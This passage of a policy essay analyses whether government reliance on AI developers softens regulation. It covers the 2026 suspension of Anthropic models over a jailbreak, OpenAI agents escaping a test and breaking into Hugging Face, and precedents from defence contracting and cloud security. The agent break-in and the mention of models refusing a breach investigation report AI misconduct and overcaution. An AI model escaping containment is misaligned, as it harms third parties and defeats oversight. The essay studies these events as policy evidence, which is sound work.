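Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the problem and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

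Anthropic's later tests suggested that the flaw was minor. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If those results are right, the shutdown deprived hackers of very little. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims before Lutnick acted.

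### Federal agencies lost access too

The order restricted foreigners and did not forbid American officials to use either model, but some officials lost access anyway. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency, which had been using an earlier Mythos model since at least April, learned that they would lose Mythos 5. A US official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Project Glasswing. Another source thought the agency might still have earlier versions under older arrangements.

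Some agencies therefore went without Mythos 5 for up to two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

This is weak evidence against the idea that a government will never disrupt its own work to restrain a supplier. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days when the order arrived, so hardly anyone could have built anything important on it. All of Anthropic's older models stayed online, including those the military had not yet replaced. Lutnick may not have expected the agencies to lose access, which happened because Anthropic could not identify foreigners. An order to switch off a model that had been running inside Maven for a year would have been much stronger evidence.

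### The doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a separate regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

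It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A user in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department did not already have that power.

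Commerce could reply that access gives the technology away because a rival can use distillation, sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The regulation on military intelligence also does not obviously justify the order, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country.

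Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, left it to a customer to bring the first legal challenge to the controls. That customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule on whether they were legal. If the department imposes such controls again, a developer with less interest in the government's goodwill might sue and win.

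### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick's letter of 26 June covered only Mythos 5. It let Anthropic and the approved institutions give their foreign staff access, but Commerce did not say how it had chosen those institutions, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. Lutnick could change the list or require licences again at any time, according to The State of AI, a news site. He lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

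By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old safeguards were weak enough to justify the shutdown.

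Anthropic also made broader promises to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, became available again before Fable 5. That order makes sense for safety, because a vetted power company is less likely to misuse Mythos 5 than an anonymous member of the public is to misuse Fable 5. A government that mainly wanted its own tools back would also have chosen that order, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

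The shutdown led to a fix but not to a safety rule. Anthropic's promises don't bind other developers, and Google and OpenAI still could not look up what kind of jailbreak would lead Commerce to withdraw a model. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because every known safeguard has some weakness. The company says it would support a power to block unsafe releases if Congress set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

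An emergency order also disrupts a dependent government less than a lasting rule would. In June, a few agencies lost access to a new model for two weeks. A permanent testing requirement could delay every new model that agencies hoped to use, so a government might readily issue an emergency order but resist a permanent requirement.

### Early access by invitation

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign a stronger version on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order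 After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Fried calls this access a requirement, but the order describes it as voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

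The order reflects the government's interest as a customer throughout. It directs officials to help agencies get access to the powerful models that the framework covers, where appropriate. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The NSA knows hacking better than almost any other agency, but it also wants the models for its own work. It might prefer a test that gives it early access to new models over one that keeps dangerous models off the market.

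The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how voluntary access could work. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after Commerce had tested it further and approved it, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

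No law required the delay of nearly two weeks, but the government's request was more persuasive because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models to a surprise order. The government got roughly what a rule requiring testing before release would have given it, though only for one model and only while the threat was recent. The Pentagon was then testing OpenAI's models as replacements for Claude, so dependence did not stop officials from asking for the delay.

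### After the July break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter dated 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators cited the breach as a reason the government "cannot be passive" (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked the administration to explain within 30 days what standards and legal powers it used to restrict models, and to work with Congress on a permanent framework.

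The senators reviewed the administration's actions against the Anthropic models and its talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but mentioned no order against OpenAI over the breach. They would probably have mentioned one if Commerce had issued it by then. An actual intrusion into another company's network therefore seems to have brought nothing in the first few weeks comparable to the worldwide shutdown prompted by a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial.

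The two cases differed in ways unrelated to dependence. Export controls are poorly suited to an accident during a test inside the United States. Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the senators said that nobody had instructed OpenAI's models to do this, and the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. It is also unclear whether this was forbearance, a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule it could enforce. The federal government had no standard process for dealing with unsafe frontier models, as Rasser points out, so there may have been no suitable rule to enforce.

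The White House's broader answer was a voluntary accord. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they planned to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This form of control closely matches the July break-in.

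Each company also promised to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

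These promises could still improve safety. An outside auditor may find problems that a company would have missed, and missing a public deadline would embarrass the company. But the companies set their own standards, and the government has no stated penalty for ignoring them. The White House was considering making the accord binding when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

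Dependence could affect the accord through the people who run it. Emil Michael is a vice chair of the task force that meets the companies. He also led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and needs new suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks. He knows the products well, and he has a reason to keep OpenAI, Google and SpaceX willing to supply the Pentagon.

### The states went to court

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Eight state attorneys general had sued the company over ChatGPT a month earlier, following Florida's suit in June. They accuse OpenAI of presenting the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling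 Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users.

California's case is closer to what a safety rule would cover, because it concerns how a developer contains its models during testing. The October suits are about a consumer product and what OpenAI told the public about it. If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to pay or to change its behaviour. The judgment would not bind Anthropic or Google, though it could influence them.

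The states can buy ChatGPT on the same discounted terms as federal agencies, but that does not show how much any of the suing states would lose without it. Their office work would probably not suffer much, since federal civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. States also have no equivalent of the NSA or the Pentagon's classified networks, where reliance on particular models is greatest.

The lawsuits fit the theory that governments act more freely when they depend less on a supplier, but they are not strong evidence for it. Most attorneys general are elected separately from the governor and do not run the agencies that buy software. They can also sue under existing law, while a federal official who wants a new testing rule may have to persuade Congress first.

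### Is dependence the reason for federal leniency?

Federal officials have plenty of other reasons to go easy on AI developers. Each would lead to a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Officials should be lenient about | Officials should be tougher on |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Models that agencies use and cannot easily replace | New models and replaceable suppliers |
| Ideology | Any general regulation, whoever buys the product | Companies they regard as political opponents |
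| Competition with China | Risks from American models at home | Foreign access to those models |
| Lobbying | Companies with access to senior officials | Companies whose rivals or partners have better access |
| Fear of slowing growth | Anything that could reduce investment | Cases where action is brief or cheap |

The timing favors ideology over dependence as an explanation for the administration's reluctance to regulate AI firms. In May 2025, the administration announced that it was dropping a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model weights, saying the rule stifled innovation. This was months before the one-dollar deals and GenAI.mil, when most of today's federal reliance on AI did not yet exist. Executive Order 14409 opens with the same objection to "overly burdensome regulation". A general aversion to rules does not explain the June shutdown, though hostility to Anthropic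 might. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity after the Pentagon dispute, but his own argument does not depend on that.

Competition with China explains more of the government's record. Lutnick restricted foreigners' access and named Chinese military intelligence as a danger, while Trump rejected the May draft to protect America's lead. Fried sees the June order as an extension of the controls on advanced chips. Competition also explains why officials might want to end the shutdown quickly. The senators warned that customers who could not count on American models would turn to Chinese ones, and said that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. They also noted that the company breached in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused its requests. But competition with China cannot explain everything,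 because the order cut off allies as well as rivals, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 kept the model from most Americans.

Private influence pushed policy both toward and away from stricter action. Sacks reportedly stopped a stronger executive order by urging caution, while Jassy's warning led to a shutdown. Rasser argues that when a company's unchecked claims decide public policy, the government is already captured. Amazon's motives are hard to read, because it develops its own models but also sells Claude through Bedrock, and it lost that business while Fable 5 was offline. Lobbying better explains how officials came to focus on a problem than whether they would choose to be lenient.

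Fear of slowing growth is the explanation that fits least well. A government mainly worried about investment would hardly have disabled the leading product of one of the country's most valuable AI companies without warning. State action also counts against this explanation, because California sued even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has more to lose from an AI slump than almost anywhere else.

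The best evidence that dependence restrains the government is its choice of targets. Officials acted against a model that was three days old and delayed another before its release, but left alone the models that agencies were already using. In June they treated Anthropic harshly while the Pentagon was trying to stop using its models. After July they seem to have treated OpenAI more gently, as the Pentagon was preparing to rely on it. But the administration's dislike of Anthropic would also explain why officials treated the two firms differently, and any regulator finds it easier to hold back a new product than to withdraw an old one.

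Ideology and competition with China are therefore better explanations for the lack of a general federal safety rule, since both would exist even if no agency had bought AI products. Dependence may have affected which companies and models officials were willing to act against. A clearer test would be how the government responded to a serious flaw in a model that the military could not replace, made by a company that the administration liked.

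## What defence contracting shows

The Pentagon has relied on a few weapons makers for far longer than on AI developers, and many of those weapons makers have broken the law in that time. Large contractors seem to suffer less for misconduct than small ones, but it is harder to show that this is because the government cannot replace the large ones.

### From 51 prime contractors to five

A prime contractor sells directly to the government and manages the companies that supply it with parts. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of American prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. That count leaves out other firms that sell major equipment to the military, such as the shipbuilder Huntington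 Ingalls, so the department's figures for each type of product are more useful.

| Product | US suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Budget cuts were one cause of the fall in the number of defence contractors. Mergers in the industry averaged $10–11 billion a year when defence spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years when spending rose after the attacks of September 2001. Long gaps between programmes also drove companies out. A firm that loses the competition for a new fighter may wait many years for the next one, and it cannot afford to keep its designers and factory idle until then.

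Even the remaining suppliers often face no rival bid. In the 2020 fiscal year, competitive contracts made up 50.1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, and the share is usually between 15% and 40% for weapons and other major equipment. Many of these programmes began with a competition, but once one company has built the aircraft or ship, paying a second company to learn how to make it rarely makes economic sense. The department also complains that some suppliers use their rights over designs and technical data to shut out competitors, which it calls "vendor-lock".

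Hold-up theory predicts that a buyer that depends on a few suppliers will pay more. The Pentagon reports, however, that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices. It is more concerned about shortages, weaker innovation and poor performance. If dependence has weakened the Pentagon's bargaining power, the effect may appear in how it treats suppliers that cheat or deliver late rather than in prices.

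### Do the biggest contractors pay less for fraud?

In *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) studied what happened to companies after the press reported that they were under investigation, indicted or suspended for fraud in military contracts. They measured each company's abnormal stock return, the change in its share price beyond what wider market movements would explain. This reflects what investors expect a scandal to cost the company, including fines and lost business. They classed a company as influential if it ranked among the top 100 defence contractors.

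Share prices fell on average, but significantly less for the top 100 contractors. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for company size, type of fraud and previous offences. Unranked contractors lost market value and then government revenue, and their losses were related to how much of their income came from the government. For the top 100, the changes in share value and government revenue were negligible.

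This fits the idea that the government spares contractors it needs, but the top 100 ranks companies by sales, and a large supplier of military fuel could rank high and still be easy to replace. The study also came out in 1999, so much of the conduct it covers probably dates from before the industry shrank to five large firms. The Pentagon may have treated big contractors leniently even when it still had plenty of alternatives.

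Political influence could produce the same pattern. *Negation of Sanctions*, a study of executives involved in corporate fraud, links political contributions to lighter penalties, including shorter prison terms. The link was stronger for contributions to powerful politicians, such as those still in office when the penalty was decided. Large defence contractors sell products the government needs and also have money to spend on politics, so comparing large and small firms cannot easily separate the effect of government dependence from that of political influence.

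The press reports may also mislead. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) notes that samples drawn from the press tend to contain the more visible or sensational cases. If newspapers report minor allegations against Boeing but only serious ones against a small firm, Boeing's shares will move less even if officials treat both firms alike. Controlling for the type of fraud reduces this problem but may not remove it.

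Heese and Pérez-Cavazos avoided it by using court filings. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a company on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. For 296 such allegations filed between 2000 and 2012, they tracked, over a four-year window around each filing, contracts between the accused company and the agency it had allegedly defrauded. Because the filings came at different times, the researchers could compare newly accused companies with others whose cases had not yet begun.

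Agencies did not cut the total value of their contracts with accused companies, but they replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Cost-plus contracts reimburse a company's reported costs and add a profit, which gives it more room to cheat than a fixed price does. If the case ended in a settlement, the agency then cut its spending with the company by about 15%.

Waiting for the investigation makes sense, since the government decides not to pursue most of these cases. The later cut is also evidence that contractors can lose business over fraud. But 15% is an average, and it could reflect a large cut for companies that are easy to replace and none for the maker of a nuclear submarine. The switch to fixed prices happened mainly in services, where, according to the Pentagon's competition report, there are usually several possible suppliers. An agency may find it easier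 to impose tougher terms when the company knows the agency could buy elsewhere.

### Too big to debar?

Debarment formally bars a company from receiving new government contracts, usually for misconduct. Suspension does the same temporarily, and officials can use it while an investigation is under way. Both threaten a contractor's future income, so a company that depends on government work should fear them much more than a fine.

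*FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) argues that the largest contractors need not worry about debarment, which would exclude them from government contracts. The article concerns the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. In March 2010 the British arms company BAE Systems paid about $400 million in fines over corrupt practices abroad. The US government declined to debar BAE because of the possible "collateral consequences", and over the following year awarded it contracts worth more than $6 billion.

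Suppose a bribe wins a contract that brings $100 million in profit, and prosecutors catch one bribe in ten. If the company keeps the profit even when caught, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make bribery unprofitable on average. Courts seldom impose fines that large, but losing several years of federal contracts could easily cost a large contractor more. Stevenson and Wagoner want the government to spread its purchases among more companies so that prosecutors can credibly threaten that loss.

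The Pentagon appears to suspend or debar few of the contractors implicated in fraud. Between 2013 and 2017 it awarded more than $334 billion in contracts to companies that had faced fraud charges, fines, convictions or settlements, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), a research group. The Pentagon's report on those years named only nine firms that it had suspended or debarred. An earlier Pentagon report showed a similar pattern, and the Project on Government Oversight, in *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars*, criticised the department for not suspending or debarring the vast majority of the contractors involved.

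Outside the Pentagon, debarment for foreign bribery is even rarer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found it in two of 427 cases, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?*. We cannot tell from such totals whether dependence is the reason. Some of the 427 defendants may have sold nothing to any government, and a company with dozens of divisions can settle a small case in one of them while its other contracts add to the Pentagon's total. A better test would compare large and small firms that had committed similar misconduct.

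Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about the federal AI discounts, argues in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that Stevenson and Wagoner misunderstand what debarment is for. Federal purchasing rules allow officials to use it only to protect the government, not to punish past misconduct, so they must consider whether the company can be trusted now. If BAE had dismissed the people responsible and tightened its controls, continuing to buy from it could be a correct use of the rules, regardless of the company's size.

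Tillipman's reply weakens the evidence for leniency, since debarments would be rare if most companies reformed once they were caught. But dependence can still affect the decision. An official whose job is to protect the government may conclude that losing the only maker of a missile would hurt it more than dealing with a company of doubtful honesty. A small firm with the same record and several competitors would get no such benefit. The rules can therefore favour an indispensable supplier even when officials apply them faithfully.

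Congress has considered taking away that discretion. In 2010 the House passed a bill that would have made debarment mandatory for foreign bribery, but it died in the Senate. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, which calls debarment the corporate "death penalty", expressed relief at the bill's failure in *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* The Department of Defense (2011) also told Congress that such measures should remain discretionary, arguing that officials need to be able to act early in an investigation instead of waiting for a conviction.

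The fear of collateral damage has some basis. Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues studied what happened to federal purchasing after antitrust cases against contractors. Companies that were not defendants, especially small ones, gained market share, but the work in those markets got worse. The decline was concentrated in complex projects and among new entrants, with little sign of it in simple purchases of goods. A government that punishes the maker of a complicated system may therefore get late or faulty work, though this probably won't happen if it punishes a supplier of simple goods such as furniture.

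The Global Anticorruption Blog discusses partial debarment as a compromise, in which a company is excluded from only some government business. The Air Force had already tried something like this with Boeing.

### Boeing's suspension in 2003

In 1998 the Air Force divided 28 satellite launches between two new rockets, giving 19 to Boeing's Delta IV and nine to Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. Boeing later turned out to have held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during the competition. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units involved in space launch and moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed Martin. It also let Lockheed Martin prepare a launch site in California, where Boeing had been due to have the only site for the new rockets. The Air Force put the cost to Boeing at about $1 billion.

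The Air Force could impose such a severe penalty on Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, because Lockheed Martin had a rocket that could do much of the same work. The rest of Boeing kept selling aircraft and satellites to the military.

The suspension had exceptions even within the launch business. Purchasing rules let an agency buy from a suspended company if it has a compelling reason, and the government granted waivers for Boeing launches during the suspension. A waiver protects a mission that no other supplier can launch, but it also lets the suspended company keep the work for which the government needs it most, while losing work that others could have done.

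The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005, after about 20 months. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle both this affair and a separate scandal over its hiring of an Air Force procurement official, and it avoided criminal charges. By the end of that year, Boeing and Lockheed Martin had combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The Federal Trade Commission expected the loss of competition to do harm, but it allowed the venture because the Pentagon wanted to keep both rockets available. If either company had stolen documents after that, the Air Force would have had no independent rival to move the launches to.

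The Boeing case therefore supports Stevenson and Wagoner on one point, since the Air Force punished Boeing while it had an alternative and the government then approved a merger that removed the alternative. It is less clear that the waivers were lenient, because delaying satellites that warn of missiles or guide ships would have punished the military for Boeing's conduct.

### The SpaceX dispute of 2025

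SpaceX ended the joint venture's monopoly. It sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete, won certification for military launches the next year, and by 2025 was flying nearly all of the main national security missions. Within about a decade, the government had gone from depending on one supplier to depending on another. The Pentagon's competition report missed SpaceX's entry into the market, listing Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the only two makers of expendable launch vehicles in 2020, perhaps because SpaceX reuses part of its rocket.

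On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

The administration did look into carrying out Trump's threat. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun reviewing SpaceX's federal contracts within days of the quarrel, but had concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Defense Department and NASA needed the work.

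Each side had threatened to do something that would have hurt itself badly. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft, and SpaceX would have lost a major customer and probably its reputation for reliability. In terms of the bargaining example, both would have lost heavily from a breakdown, and neither gained much by pointing this out.

The review is good evidence that the government depended on SpaceX, but weaker evidence about law enforcement, because Trump was angry about Musk's criticism and had not accused SpaceX of an offence. Dependence is arguably useful when it stops a president from cancelling contracts out of spite, but these contracts would have been just as hard to cancel if investigators had found serious fraud.

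### Did the launch regulator go easier on SpaceX?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and is responsible for protecting people on the ground and in the air. It does not buy rockets, but other parts of the government do, so it resembles an AI safety regulator more than the Pentagon does. If their reliance on SpaceX weakened the FAA, its enforcement should have softened as SpaceX took over more launches.

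The FAA seems to have become stricter with SpaceX between 2020 and 2024. In December 2020 SpaceX flew a Starship prototype without meeting the FAA's requirements on blast risk. The agency ordered an investigation but imposed no fine. In February 2023 it proposed a $175,000 penalty because SpaceX had not submitted collision data before a launch the previous year. After the first full Starship flight wrecked its launch pad that April, the agency grounded the rocket until November and required 63 corrective actions. In September 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009 for SpaceX's alleged use of unapproved facilities or procedures in two 2023 launches, and Musk threatened to sue.

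These sums are small for SpaceX, which took in $633,009 roughly every 18 minutes in 2025. However, Congress limits the fine for each violation, so the low figure does not show that the FAA was being lenient. Grounding a rocket costs the company far more, and the FAA was willing to do that while NASA was relying on Starship to land astronauts on the Moon.

The FAA looks more lenient in 2025. Starship broke up in flight in January, and the FAA let it fly again in March before the investigation was finished. That flight also failed and scattered debris. In May the agency approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, up from five. But it also enlarged the danger zone for the next flight. Its rules already allowed a rocket to fly again during an open investigation if the agency was satisfied about public safety.

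Musk was working for Trump in early 2025, and his team was cutting staff and spending across the government, including at the agencies that regulated his companies. That would explain any softening more directly than the military's need for rockets, which had been growing for years while the fines went up. The enforcement record up to mid-2025 does little to support the idea that a regulator weakens steadily as other agencies come to rely on the company it oversees.

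### How far AI firms resemble defence contractors

Classified networks are where AI contracting most resembles defence contracting. Few companies are approved to supply models for them, just as few make missiles. A waiver for a Boeing launch and the six months the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude both let the government keep using a supplier it had decided to exclude but could not immediately do without.

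Replacing Claude took months, though, while a new fighter or submarine takes many years. AI developers also stay in business when they lose a government contract, because most of their revenue comes from other customers. OpenAI, for example, would go on improving ChatGPT for everyone else. Most large defence firms depend mainly on government contracts, so a missile maker that loses a competition may close its production line, permanently reducing the Pentagon's choice of suppliers.

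This difference in revenue should make debarment alone less of a threat to Anthropic or Google than to Lockheed Martin, since Karpoff and colleagues found that the unranked contractors' losses were related to how much of their revenue came from the government. But it also means the government can exclude an AI developer without fear of destroying it. Officials may hesitate to debar the only maker of a tank engine because the factory might never reopen. They have no such reason to spare an AI company, and they can return to it later, as the health department did with Claude.

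SpaceX fits neither description neatly, because it supplies both Grok and rockets. If Grok proved unsafe, officials could replace it within months, but they might hesitate to anger a company whose rockets would take much longer to replace. Counting the substitutes for Grok would not capture the government's dependence on the rockets.

Most of the defence cases also involve a company that cheated its customer, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to pursue a contractor that overcharges it. An unsafe AI model may mostly harm people who never bought it, as happened in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and an agency that is happy with the product has less reason to push for a penalty. If officials are sometimes lenient even when the government is the victim, they could be more lenient when the victim is someone else. The FAA is the better precedent because it protected the public from a company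 that other agencies needed. A licensing law let it ground the company's rocket, but no federal agency has an equivalent power over frontier models.

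## What cloud computing shows

Cloud providers resemble AI developers more closely than weapons makers do. They rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet to customers of every kind, so they can survive losing a government contract. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also host frontier models for government agencies. Amazon opened the commercial market in 2006, so governments had many years to become dependent on cloud providers before they began buying AI models in bulk.

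### How customers get stuck

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. Some customers stay because they are satisfied, but the CMA also found that leaving is expensive and technically difficult.

One expense is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. The fee most affects customers that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. For example, a tax office that wanted to analyse its records on a rival provider's cloud might have to pay each time it sent them there.

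Technical differences between providers add to the cost. Each provider's databases and security controls have their own features and interfaces, so engineers may have to rewrite a program before it will run on another provider's cloud. Splitting the program between two clouds can slow it down. Staff who know Azure, Microsoft's cloud, also need retraining before they can run Amazon's.

Microsoft has a further advantage because many organisations already use its other software, such as Windows Server. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. In those cases, a rival that matched Microsoft's price would lose money on the software.

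In the United States, security certification further limits the choice of provider. Cloud services for federal agencies go through an authorisation programme called FedRAMP, so a rival that has not finished the process is of little use to an agency that wants to leave its provider now.

The CMA accepted some practices that tie customers to a provider. It cleared discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending, because rivals can profitably compete with those discounts. It also found that free credits were not harming competition at the time.

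An AI model should be easier to leave than a cloud, since it usually doesn't hold the customer's stored data. But staff habits and the need for security approval make both harder to leave, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. AI may also make it easier to switch clouds, since the CMA expects coding agents to do some of the code rewriting that switching requires.

### The 2023 break-in at Microsoft

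In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. They got into the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it.

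When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass called a token and sign it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it work for government accounts too. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

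The State Department noticed the intrusion in June and told Microsoft. It had set up an alert using a log of who opened which mailbox, and Microsoft gave that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

The Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up by the Department of Homeland Security, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also published a likely explanation for the theft in September 2023. It soon realised it had no evidence for this explanation but did not correct it until the following March, so for six months agencies that wanted to judge the safety of Microsoft's cloud were relying on a mistaken account from the company.

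The government's dependence on Microsoft did not stop the Board from criticising the company. It said Microsoft should be held to the highest standards partly because its products are so important. But the Board could only make recommendations. It advised Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan for security reform and to consider pausing new features in the meantime.

Regulators had few powers to go further. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked cloud firms to disclose incidents "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation to report", and it urged the government to create a process for re-examining authorised services after a serious incident. Financial regulators have rules for critical technology suppliers, but no American agency had comparable authority over the security of cloud providers in general. That gap is enough to explain why no regulator withdrew Microsoft's services, whether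 or not dependence also played a part.

It does not explain what agencies bought, because they can choose another supplier without a new law. In May 2024, a month after the Board published its findings, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt accused the Defense Department of "doubling down on a failed strategy of increasing its dependence on Microsoft", according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Microsoft promised to put security "above all else".

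In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the Homeland Security Department's other advisory committees. This broke up one of the few bodies that had publicly investigated a supplier the government could not easily replace, though the dismissals were too broad to suggest a favour to Microsoft.

### Free upgrades that agencies kept

By 2023, an earlier security failure had made the government more dependent on Microsoft. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies. Wyden called on the government to "reevaluate its dependence on Microsoft" before giving the company more contracts. The White House instead asked Microsoft and other technology companies to help improve federal security.

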